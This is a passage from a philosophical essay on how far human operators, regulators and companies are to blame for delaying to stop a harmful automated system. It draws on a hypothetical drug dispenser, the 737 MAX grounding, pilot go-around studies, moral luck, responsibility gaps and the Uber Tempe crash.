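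Quinn concludes that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will still look attractive when he reaches it. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy replied in 1997 that neighbouring settings may differ in how much they hurt even if he cannot tell them apart on a single trial. Over many trials, he might report slightly more pain at the higher one. If so, some of the weekly offers are bad, and he does not need a plan to see that he should refuse them.

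That reply fits the dispenser well. Only three of the operator's forty minutes of delay made a difference to a patient, so almost any one of them looks harmless afterwards. But she could not tell which three they were, and when the fault is certain, each minute of delay causes a tenth of an overdose on average, or four overdoses over forty minutes. Unlike the self-torturer, who hurts only himself, she is also putting other people at risk without their agreement.

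She may also be making a mistake in arithmetic. At 10:20 she compares one more minute of the fault, which causes 0.1 overdose, with a stop, which does as much harm as 2 overdoses, and concludes that waiting does less harm. But if she is going to stop the machine anyway, waiting only postpones the harm of the stop until 10:21. Waiting helps only if she will learn something in that minute or make the stop safer.

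The formula for doubt can lead to the same problem. Suppose the chance of a fault is 50% and the operator waits because the pharmacist promises a result in 15 minutes, which is within the 20-minute limit. At 10:15 the pharmacist asks for another 15 minutes, and at 10:30 for 15 more. The formula permits each extension because the harm already done is the same whatever she does next. By 10:45 the expected harm from waiting has reached 2.25 overdoses, compared with 2 for an immediate stop, and she still has no answer. Her error is to trust the pharmacist's third promise as much as his first. Any overdose she sees in the meantime should also raise her estimate of p.

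Quinn would advise the operator to set a limit at 10:00 and stop the machine if no answer has come by then. Victorian railways had a similar rule. Crews warned an approaching train by placing small explosive charges on the rail, and a driver who set one off had to stop and then go forward cautiously. Perez quotes the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which required drivers to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. An operator who adopts this rule does not have to keep deciding whether to wait longer.

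### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down without any command from the pilots. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the authority to ground the 737 MAX, and did so on 13 March 2019 (FAA, *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline*, 2022). Three days earlier, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX had crashed with MCAS again pushing the nose down, bringing the number of people killed in the two crashes to 346.

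In the meantime, the FAA had issued an emergency directive on 7 November that reminded pilots of an existing procedure for switching off the motor that was pushing the nose down. Neither the directive nor a bulletin Boeing had sent to airlines the day before mentioned MCAS by name. The FAA had also decided that Boeing would have to redesign MCAS, and it expected the new software by July 2019.

On 3 December the FAA estimated that, without new software, a planned fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over thirty years, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. This was the estimate with the directive in force, assuming that one pilot in a hundred would fail to respond correctly. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives 15.4 crashes over about 45 years.

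The FAA's defence is that it made the estimate to decide how quickly Boeing had to fix the software. FlightGlobal reports that, according to Boeing, the FAA's review board considered the directive and the bulletin sufficient until the software was fixed. The defence is stronger than it may sound, because the FAA never proposed to let the aircraft fly unrepaired for thirty years. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for thirty years and 15.4 of them crash, there is one crash for about every 9,400 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for the eight months until July would add up to some 270 aircraft-years, so by the FAA's own figures the chance of another crash before the repair was about 3 per cent. The committee's summary of the estimate, one fatal crash every two years, makes the immediate risk look about ten times as high because it averages over a much larger future fleet.

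A 3 per cent chance of losing a full aircraft still amounts to about five deaths on average. The FAA had to weigh these deaths mainly against cancelled flights and lost revenue, although some passengers might have driven instead and died on the roads. Someone who shares Scanlon's view of the transmitter room would not let inconvenience to many travellers outweigh the deaths of a few. But aviation always carries some risk of death, and a regulator that refused to weigh that risk against the value of travel would have to ground every aircraft.

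The 3 per cent figure is also only as reliable as the assumption about pilots. By December 2018, investigators knew of two crews who had faced the fault, and one of them had crashed. The committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. It found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. If one crew in ten would fail, the chance of a crash before July rises to about one in four. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) recommended changes to the method behind the estimate. The FAA declined to discuss the December assessment with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

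Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft as soon as it had the estimate. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, told the committee that the agency had not known the root cause of the crash. He later wrote that it had known after the crash that a faulty sensor had set off MCAS. So the FAA already knew there was a fault, and was relying on pilots while it waited for the repair.

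The FAA also had options short of a grounding. It could have named MCAS in its directive, so that pilots knew which system they might have to counteract, and it could have tried to hold back new aircraft until Boeing had changed the software. Instead, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. Each delivery exposed more people to a fault that the company and the regulator had agreed to remove. The two measures would have cost far less than a grounding, and it is hard to find a good reason for not taking them.

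It is uncertain whether an American grounding in December would have saved the people on the Ethiopian flight. The order the FAA eventually issued covered only American airlines and American airspace. Other countries might have followed, since the FAA had certified the aircraft, but they were not required to.

The FAA had a much weaker case for waiting after the second crash, on 10 March. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the European regulator did so the day after that. On the evening of 12 March, the FAA announced that its review provided no basis for a grounding and that no other authority had supplied data to justify one. The following morning, Boeing showed the FAA that the two aircraft had followed similar flight paths, and that a part from the wreckage indicated the wing flaps had been up, the position in which MCAS operates. The FAA then grounded the fleet. AVweb's *DOT’s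 Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that government reviewers attributed the delay to the FAA's wish for more detailed data, and did not find that managers had overruled staff who wanted a grounding.

Wanting better data is reasonable, but regulators still have to decide whether aircraft should fly while investigators collect it. The FAA had certified the MAX only two years earlier, and the fleet had never exceeded 387 aircraft, so two crashes had occurred in fewer than 800 aircraft-years. That rate was more than twenty times what the FAA had estimated in December. U.S. airlines were flying 74 of the aircraft. Grounding them for three days would have meant cancelled flights, and the FAA could have lifted the grounding if the two crashes had turned out to have different causes.

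## Why operators hesitate and what excuses them

An operator who had no justification for waiting may still have an excuse, in which case she was wrong to wait but is not fully to blame. An excuse may apply to only part of a delay. Shock, for example, might excuse the first minute of a forty-minute delay but not the rest.

Whether an operator has an excuse depends largely on why she hesitated. Some causes of hesitation are common enough that psychologists have measured them.

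### How often people leave a stop unused

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents of AI harm that Perez analysed, nothing stopped the system. In 340 of these, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not in place, because nobody had built the technology or nobody had the legal authority to require its use.

Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify every incident from its summary and news reports, each without seeing the other's answers. Where they disagreed, he decided the case himself or applied rules he had fixed beforehand. The models agreed in about 80 per cent of incidents on what, if anything, had stopped the system, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, most of them difficult, and changed the answer in five.

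The figure of 340 is the most relevant to hesitation, but it may be too high. In 273 of the 972 incidents, the models disagreed about whether a stop was available or merely possible, and Perez counted it as available where no other rule settled the matter. He also counted a stop as available if somebody could have invoked a legal power, whether or not that person knew of the harm. The incidents come from a public database of reported harms, which will miss many cases where an operator stopped a machine in time. Unused stops are common among reported harms, but these figures don't measure how often operators who know of a harm wait.

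Airline pilots are a closer comparison because they have an explicit rule. If an approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or descending too steeply when it reaches a certain height, the crew must go around, which means breaking off the landing, climbing away and trying again. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, report that crews do this in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches, a figure they took from earlier analyses they describe as somewhat subjective. People in the industry told them privately that airlines tracking the rate found 3 to 5 per cent, except for a couple that came close to 100.

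Some of the crews who landed may have been right to land. Going around has its own risks, and pilots reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome. Blajev and Curtis also suspect that the usual criteria require crews to abandon some approaches that pose very little risk.

Researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots to find out why crews continue unstable approaches. They asked those who had recently experienced both a go-around and an unstable landing to describe one of them, chosen at random.

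| Pilot's answer | Describing a go-around | Describing an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable (six-point scale) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Colleagues or professional pressure influenced me (four-point scale) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Company pressure to land influenced me (four-point scale) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| We should not have made the decision we did (six-point scale) | 1.43 | 4.15 |

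The pilots who landed mostly remembered that the approach had seemed manageable. Their memories may be unreliable, since a safe landing makes the approach look less dangerous in hindsight. But if they are right, many crews underestimated the risk rather than knowingly taking a serious one.

### Preferring harm by omission

Other people hesitate because a harm they fail to prevent seems less bad than one they cause, a preference psychologists call omission bias. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, told 53 undergraduates about a disease that kills 10 children in 10,000 and a vaccine that prevents it but has fatal side effects, then asked for the highest vaccine death rate a government should accept in a compulsory programme. Any rate up to 9 in 10,000 would save lives overall, but 23 per cent of the students would accept no deaths at all, and 57 per cent set a limit between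 1 and 8. When the students imagined that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, 47 per cent accepted the highest rate, up from 9 per cent.

Some students objected to compulsion, so not every low limit reflected bias. But the difference between the two versions suggests that the students gave special weight to children who would have been safe if nobody had acted. The heart patient on the ward is like those children because the dispenser is not harming him. An operator may therefore fear hurting him by pressing stop more than she fears the overdoses that other patients will receive if she does not.

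Ritov and Baron also found that missing information made people more reluctant to act. Their subjects were less willing to vaccinate a child after hearing that some children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine, although no available test could identify those children and the overall risk was the same. An operator may likewise keep the machine running because she wants to know what caused the fault, even if nobody can tell her yet.

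Psychologists disagree about how general omission bias is. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, challenge the evidence from vaccination. Critics have argued that choices about children's lives are too complex to test for the bias, and that it may appear only when each subject compares an act with an omission. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, addressed both points by repeating a 1991 experiment with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one version of an everyday story. In one story, a tennis player knows his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing, and either recommends the dressing or says nothing when his opponent orders it. Participants judged recommending the dressing more immoral than staying silent, by a little under half a standard deviation.

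*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, gives an average effect for omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, and there was some evidence that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished. Omission bias may therefore better explain how observers will judge an operator than why she waited.

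The bias may also be weaker in people with an operator's duties. Ritov and Baron cite earlier work in which people in a position of responsibility showed the opposite bias, and the meta-analysis found tentative signs that a person's role matters. If an operator says that anyone would have preferred to do nothing, the experimental evidence for her claim comes mostly from people who did not have her job.

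### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is a tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking other evidence. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch a set of gauges in a simulated flying task. Some students also had a computer that usually alerted them to problems. When the computer missed a problem, those students responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges.

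People may trust a machine even after seeing it fail. In a 2016 experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues, a robot guided 26 people to a room, and half of them saw it lose its way. When smoke and a fire alarm followed, all 26 let the robot lead them out, although some may have guessed that the emergency was staged.

Automation bias could explain why an operator misses a fault, or believes the dispenser's normal-looking display over a nurse who says her patient is turning blue. It explains much less of the delay after 10:00, when the operator already accepts that the dispenser is giving overdoses.

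### Fearing blame for a needless stop

If an operator stops a machine that turns out to be sound, everyone on the ward knows who made the painkillers late, but if she leaves a doubtful machine running and nothing happens, nobody may ever mention it. Ritov and Baron (1995), in *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, found a similar imbalance in how people judge decisions. In a scenario about whether to change a production process, people preferred changing it when they did not know the outcome. But once they learned that the rejected option would have turned out even better, they judged acting more harshly than not acting. An operator who stops a sound machine risks being judged with the same hindsight.

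Formal punishment does not seem to be what keeps pilots from going around. Depending on the group, only 3 to 7 per cent said their company reprimanded pilots for go-arounds, while 43 to 50 per cent said it reprimanded them for unstable approaches. What colleagues say may matter more. Blajev and Curtis report that 56 per cent of pilots who went around recalled someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13 per cent of those who landed. The prompt may have caused the go-around, or the approach may have been so bad that someone was bound to speak up.

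Fear of embarrassment is a poor excuse for leaving patients in danger. It is a better excuse if the hospital has fired people for stopping a system unnecessarily, because the operator then had more to lose and needed more courage to act well.

### Ignorance

Ignorance excuses an operator only for what she did not know and had no duty to find out. Suppose her screen shows that a system is giving patients doses of a drug 5 per cent above the limit, when the doses are really five times the limit. If she leaves the system running, she is to blame for letting patients receive slightly too much of the drug, but not for knowingly risking their lives.

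An operator who deliberately avoids looking at the screen cannot use ignorance as an excuse. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully ignorant if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. An operator who turns her screen to the wall after the first alarm meets both conditions, but one who is too busy with another patient to read the screen does not meet the second.

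Even so, wilful ignorance may not always be as bad as knowledge. The legal philosopher David Luban suggested in 1999 that we ask what the person would have done if she had known. Some operators avoid the screen so they can carry on with a clear conscience, but would have carried on even if they had looked. Others avoid it because they know they would act if they learned the truth. The second kind is less indifferent to her patients, though she has still risked their safety to avoid an unpleasant decision.

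An operator may also know all the facts but believe that waiting is acceptable because everyone on the ward lets alarms ring. Gideon Rosen thinks that such moral ignorance excuses her unless she is to blame for it. Elizabeth Harman disagreed in a 2011 paper, arguing that false moral beliefs can come from caring too little about what matters. Harman's view is more convincing here, because an operator needs no unusual insight to see that people should not go on receiving overdoses while someone could easily prevent it.

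### Inability and shock

Inability excuses the operator only for what she could not do. If the wire behind the button has snapped, she is not to blame for failing to stop the dispenser, but she can still be to blame for failing to warn the nurses. If the wire snapped last week and she skipped the test at 9:45, she is to blame for not discovering that the button did not work.

Shock leaves an operator temporarily unable to respond. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of an airliner just after it took off from New York, and its pilots landed it on the Hudson River. Investigators later used a simulator to test whether the crew could have returned to an airport. Pilots who turned back immediately sometimes reached a runway. When the investigators added thirty-five seconds for recognising the problem and choosing a response, the attempt failed. It would have been unfair to blame the real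 crew for not turning back while they were still working out what had happened.

The law makes a similar allowance. In *Brown v. United States* (1921), a self-defence case, Justice Holmes wrote that "detached reflection cannot be demanded in the presence of an uplifted knife." An operator who reads an alarm at 10:00 and stares at it for thirty seconds deserves the same patience. By 10:20 the excuse is much weaker, because twenty minutes is enough time to recover, or at least to call for help. If she is still frozen, she may be ill, in which case inability excuses her.

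Shock excuses a shorter delay when the operator is trained. The hospital pays her partly so that someone on the ward will know what to do when an alarm sounds, and she has agreed to be that person. She therefore has less excuse than a visitor would for freezing for five minutes.

### Orders and threats

Suppose a manager rings at 10:10 and tells the operator to keep the dispenser running. Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale showed how hard such an instruction can be to resist. In the study he published in 1963, 26 of 40 men obeyed an experimenter's instructions to keep giving what they believed were electric shocks, up to the machine's highest level. When the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone, only about a fifth went that far. The pressure made stopping harder, but the men who refused show that it was possible.

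An order can also change what the operator has reason to believe. If the manager says the pharmacist has tested the drug and found the doses correct, the operator may reasonably trust him, and her excuse is ignorance. If he says the overdoses are real but the ward is behind schedule, she has learned nothing that would excuse her. Article 33 of the Rome Statute takes a similar approach to soldiers. An order can relieve a soldier of responsibility for a war crime only if he was legally obliged to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful.

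Threats excuse more than orders do, but in law even a threat of death does not excuse everything. In 1995 Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, helped shoot unarmed Muslim men after the fall of Srebrenica. He said he had refused at first, and his commander had told him he could line up with the victims if he felt sorry for them. The appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal held by three to two that duress could reduce his sentence but could not fully excuse killing innocent people. One of the dissenters, Antonio Cassese, argued that the law should not require a man to die when his death would save nobody.

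An operator whom a gunman forbids to press stop is easier to defend than Erdemović, because he killed people himself and she only allows the overdoses. Many people would say that she is justified in staying still, not just excused. If the threat is only to her job, she has no defence of duress in English law, which requires a threat of death or serious injury that a sober person of reasonable firmness would have given in to. The risk of dismissal may lessen her moral blame a little, but most people would expect her to accept it to save a patient from serious injury.

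### Weakness of will

An operator might decide at 10:20 that she must press stop immediately, and still not do it. She keeps putting it off because she dreads the shouting that will follow, not because she is still weighing up the decision.

An operator who delays for forty minutes because she dreads an angry colleague seems to be weak rather than unable to act, but the difference is hard to state. In a 1977 paper, Gary Watson doubted that one can draw it by saying that the weak person could have resisted her desire and the compulsive person could not. He suggested that a weak person gives in to a desire that someone with normal self-control would resist, whereas a compulsive desire would defeat even normal self-control. On his view, we blame the weak person for not having developed or maintained that self-control. An operator with normal self-control could face an angry colleague, so dread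 does not excuse the delay, though a paralysing phobia might.

### A bias that the operator has trained against

Suppose the hospital has taught the operator about omission bias and automation bias, and she shows both anyway. In a 2016 paper, Dana Nelkin argued that a person is less to blame for acting wrongly when acting rightly would have been harder. A bias can make acting rightly harder, and the operator may not notice it because she may feel that she is just being careful.

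Training does not always help. In 2000 Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow a computer's mistaken advice, but no better at noticing problems the computer had missed. Working in pairs did not help either. If the operator's training was of this kind, it would be unfair to blame her more for missing a fault just because she had been warned about missing faults.

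But people can often do otherwise even when most of them don't. A couple of airlines apparently get nearly all their crews to go around, presumably with pilots much like everyone else's. An operator can also counter a bias without relying on willpower. She can set a time limit in advance, as Quinn would advise, and ask a nurse to tell her when it is up. If she knows that she tends to hesitate, she has a reason to take such precautions.

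A predictable bias gives a trained operator a partial excuse for failing to notice the fault, but hardly any for leaving the machine on once she knows about it. If her training described the bias without giving her a practical way to counter it, some of the blame belongs to the hospital.

### What raises or lowers the blame

A longer delay usually deserves more blame, but the blame doesn't grow in proportion to the delay. An operator may spend the first minute in shock and the next few checking the reading. By the thirty-fifth minute, neither explains the delay, and she has had many chances to reconsider. She may also have watched another patient receive an overdose. Still, an operator who delays for an hour because she has misunderstood the alarm can be less blameworthy than one who understands it and delays for two minutes.

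The easier the machine is to stop, the less excuse the operator has for delay. She cannot appeal to effort or danger if the button is under her hand, but she may have a full excuse, or even a justification, when the only switch is down four flights of stairs in a burning building.

An operator's certainty about the harm matters because someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of harm believes she is taking a smaller risk than someone who is sure of it. But a low estimate does not lessen her blame if she adopted it because it was convenient. An operator who tells herself that alarms are usually false, without ever having checked, is close to being wilfully ignorant.

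Motive can outweigh all of these. P. F. Strawson argued in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that we resent people mainly for the ill will or indifference their conduct expresses. An operator who waits three minutes because she enjoys seeing a patient suffer shows him more ill will than one who waits forty minutes because she is terrified of doing the wrong thing. The first operator deserves more blame, even though the second may do far more harm and the hospital may have better reason to move her to another job.

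### Two delays and one set of injuries

Suppose another ward has the same dispenser with the same fault. Its operator also learns of the fault at 10:00, waits for the same bad reason and presses stop at 10:40. But at 10:05, without telling the operator, a nurse unhooks the patients' lines to clean them, so the later doses drip into a tray. The first operator's delay let three overdoses reach patients, but none reach them in this ward.

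Many people would blame the first operator more, even though the two differ only in what a nurse happened to do. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made this problem famous in a pair of 1976 papers, and Williams named it moral luck. Nagel starts from the principle that we should not judge people for what is beyond their control, but points out that we often do, as when we condemn a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian more than one who happens to meet nobody. The principle also undermines judgments about much more than outcomes. It was luck that the operator was on duty when the fault appeared, and perhaps luck that she grew up timid. Nagel fears that if we set aside everything that depends on luck, nothing will remain for us to judge.

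Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that no spectator feels, which Williams calls agent-regret, and we would think worse of him if he got over it too quickly.

Norvin Richards argued in 1986 that we blame people more when they cause damage because we rarely know exactly how careless they were, so we treat the damage as evidence of it. This cannot explain a difference in blame between the two operators, because we know they behaved identically. There is some evidence that the difference fades when people have this knowledge. In experiments that Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery published in 2019, most people who compared a lucky and an unlucky person side by side judged them equally blameworthy.

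Zimmerman accepts that the first operator is responsible for *more things*, since she is to blame for overdoses and the second is not. But he denies that she is *more to blame*. Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame gives the same result, because it depends on what each operator believed, not on what the nurse did.

Zimmerman extends this reasoning to circumstances. Imagine a third operator whose machine never failed, but who would have waited forty minutes if it had. On his view, she is as much to blame as the other two, though there is nothing she is to blame *for*. That is hard to accept, because she has not neglected anyone. One could reply that blame depends on actual choices, and that only the first two operators made one. They would still be equally to blame, but who faces the choice at all would depend on luck.

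Others accept that luck in outcomes matters. Margaret Urban Walker argued in 1991 that people who took responsibility only for what they controlled would be unreliable friends and colleagues, since they would feel free to walk away from any damage that was partly bad luck. A patient would not want an operator like that, but an operator can stay and help without being more to blame than a luckier colleague. Susan Wolf argued in 2001 that equally careless people are equally blameworthy, but that the one who causes harm should accept a special connection to it and to its victims.

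Wolf's position fits the two operators best. They deserve equal blame because their choices were equally bad, but only the first owes three patients an explanation, an apology and whatever help she can give them.

Employers often treat such people very differently. Most pilots who described an unstable landing said the landing itself had been normal. Many thought they should not have landed, but few reported criticism from their company. If an airline objects only when an aircraft runs off the runway, its crews learn from each lucky landing that they can safely ignore the rule. Blajev and Curtis recommend that managers follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. By the same reasoning, the hospital should investigate the second operator's forty minutes as carefully as the first's, even though only a tray needed attention afterwards.

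## How blame is shared with makers, managers and colleagues

The operator is rarely the only person at fault for the overdoses. An engineer at the dispenser's maker may have skipped a test, a manager may have warned staff not to stop the machine without permission, and a colleague may have heard the alarm and left her to deal with it. An operator who waited forty minutes may want to point to these faults, but whether they help her depends on whether her accusers want to blame someone or recover money.

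### Blame and compensation

Suppose the patients lost $90,000 in wages and medical bills. If the maker pays them $60,000, the hospital owes at most $30,000, because the patients should not recover more than they lost. Shares of compensation must add up to the whole loss, so each party gains by showing that another should pay more.

Zimmerman argued in 1985 that one person's blame does not shrink when others are also to blame, although people often assume it does. Suppose the operator has a deputy with her own stop button, who also knows of the fault and also waits. It would be strange if the operator became half as blameworthy because the deputy behaved just as badly. Sartorio likewise holds both workers in Two Buttons responsible for the explosion, although neither could have prevented it alone.

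Other people's conduct can reduce the operator's blame by changing what she knew or could do. A programmer's careless work may excuse her if it gives her a misleading screen, but she would have the same excuse if lightning had damaged the screen, so the excuse doesn't depend on the programmer being at fault. One can check any attempt to shift blame by replacing the other person's wrongdoing with an accident and asking whether the operator would still be excused. An engineer's skipping a test doesn't excuse the delay, because an operator who knows of a fault has to stop the machine whether negligence or bad luck caused it.

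The operator's delay does not excuse the engineer either. The fault could poison the patients without any further action by her, and an engineer can foresee that operators will sometimes be slow.

### The responsibility gap

It is also possible for everyone involved to have a good defence. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, quotes his definition, on which the gap arises because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He imagined an aircraft that decides for itself to bomb soldiers who are trying to surrender. Put generally, the argument is:

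1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. When a machine learns and makes its own choices, neither its makers nor its users can control or foresee what it does.
3. The machine cannot deserve blame.
4. So when such a machine does harm, nobody deserves blame for it.

Sparrow considers who could be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's choice. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose badly. The commander gave orders, but they did not determine its choice. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, since somebody ought to be responsible for deaths in war.

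*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* disputes the claim about control and foresight by comparing the user of an autonomous weapon to an officer who arms a child soldier. If the child kills civilians, most people would blame the officer because he knew something like this might happen, even though he could not control the child's choices. A user of an autonomous weapon also knows that it may kill civilians, even if she cannot say when or where. This argument covers only the kinds of harm she could have foreseen, so there may still be a gap in responsibility when a machine does something nobody had reason to expect.

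Even if Sparrow is right about everyone involved at 9:50, his argument does not excuse the operator's delay. At 10:00 she knows that the dispenser is giving overdoses, and she can stop it from giving any doses, though she cannot control how it calculates them. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, points out that programmers are far from the harm in the causal chain, and that responsibility is hard to assign when large teams make each decision. Neither problem applies to the operator, who is one person with a button in front of her. She can therefore be to blame for the three overdoses she could have prevented, even if nobody is to blame for the first two.

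Goetze accepts that nobody may be to blame for some harms, but thinks the professionals who built the machine should still take responsibility for them because of their special connection to what it does. On this view, the maker's engineers should help the patient who received the 9:50 overdose even if they tested the dispenser properly.

A responsibility gap is also different from a case in which several people are to blame. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge after sailing with its bow doors open, and nearly 200 people died. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* notes that a crew member had fallen asleep instead of closing the doors, nobody had checked them, and the designers had fitted no warning light. Several people were to blame, though it was difficult to work out how much blame each deserved. A hospital with a careless engineer, a bullying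 manager and a slow operator has the same difficulty, and should not call it a responsibility gap.

### Overseers without control

A gap in responsibility is more likely when someone has the title of overseer but cannot stop the machine. A hospital might give the overseer of a dispenser a screen with no stop button, or one with a button that works only after a manager approves, and the manager may not answer his phone. Like the operator with the snapped wire, she is not to blame for failing to stop the machine. The person who designed her job may be to blame if he knew or should have known that she couldn't stop it. If both he and the maker had good reason to think the arrangement would work, there may be nobody to blame.

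Many writers think that people should prevent such gaps by keeping *meaningful human control* over autonomous systems. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential account of this control by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which has two conditions. *Tracking* requires the machine's behaviour to depend on the relevant people's reasons, so that it would change if they did. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the machine to understand what it can do and to be in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

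At 10:00 a new and very strong reason to stop the dispenser arises. The dispenser cannot detect this reason itself, so it can track it only through the operator and her button. If the button's wire has snapped, tracking fails even if the operator is attentive and wants to act. If the button works but the hospital has put an untrained temp at the console, tracing may fail instead, unless someone else understands the machine and can answer for it.

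Control can also be good in the short term but poor in the long term. Baum and colleagues describe a self-driving car that brakes and merges correctly but does not follow its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. A dispenser might respond correctly to a patient's pulse every few minutes while preventing his doctor from weaning him off the drug. A stop button does little about such failures, because no single dose looks wrong enough to make an operator press it.

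The word "meaningful" does not specify how much control is enough. Miller (2025) notes that it could mean control that works or control that people use in a morally correct way. He also thinks control comes in degrees, so a somewhat unpredictable weapon may still be under acceptable control if, for example, it has a short range and civilians left the area long ago. For the ward, a practical test would be whether an ordinary operator on an ordinary shift could stop the dispenser before the next dose.

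*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a responsibility gap need not be a moral disaster. Blame helps to prevent further harm and affirms the victim's worth, but repairing the machine also helps to prevent harm, and a funeral also affirms the victim's worth. Hospitals can therefore do a great deal without finding a culprit. But a funeral does not tell a family why the patient died, or why the hospital put an operator in charge of a machine she could not stop.

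### Blaming the nearest person

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human closest to an automated system can be blamed for its failures despite having little control over it. She called this person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and this person absorbs blame in a way that protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

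One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room seemed to show that it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Misled by a panel that someone else had designed, the operators misread the situation and mistakenly reduced the emergency cooling.

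Experiments suggest that people tend to blame the human more. In a 2020 paper, Edmond Awad and colleagues described imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could take over, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether person or machine. When both made mistakes, as when a machine was about to hit the pedestrian and the person failed to take over, participants blamed the machine less.

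This does not prove that they were unfair to the person, since a machine that is not a moral agent deserves no blame. But people may also overlook the company that built the machine. Awad and colleagues feared that if juries set the standards for automated cars, they would underreact to faults in the automation.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary, but she was looking down for much of the journey. The police concluded that she had been streaming a television show on her phone.

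Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, and Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crossings. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had not designed that system to brake hard in an emergency. Uber relied on Vasquez to brake, but the system did not sound an alert until 0.2 seconds before the impact.

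Vasquez's fault was inattention, like that of an operator who leaves a warning unread. She did not delay in the way the dispenser's operator did, because she did not know the car was about to hit anyone. She is also not a pure example of a moral crumple zone, because she had a working brake and steering wheel, her job was to watch the road, and the investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

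The investigators gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to guard against the complacency that automation encourages. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. An Arizona prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

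Uber made several of the decisions that made Vasquez's inattention so dangerous, and those decisions would have been just as careless if she had happened to look up in time. Uber therefore shares the blame, although the legal outcome makes it look as though all of it was hers. Some of Uber's executives may even have been closer to delaying than Vasquez was, because they had days to respond to a warning, while she had only seconds to act. Days before the crash, an operations manager had emailed senior colleagues that the test cars were having too many collisions. That warning was general, so it did not give them the knowledge that the dispenser's operator had at 10:00.

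### Benavides v. Tesla

A later case in Florida shows the difference between dividing a loss and dividing blame. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that he dropped his phone and was bending to look for it when the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who had been standing beside the SUV. Like Vasquez, McGee was inattentive and did not knowingly delay.

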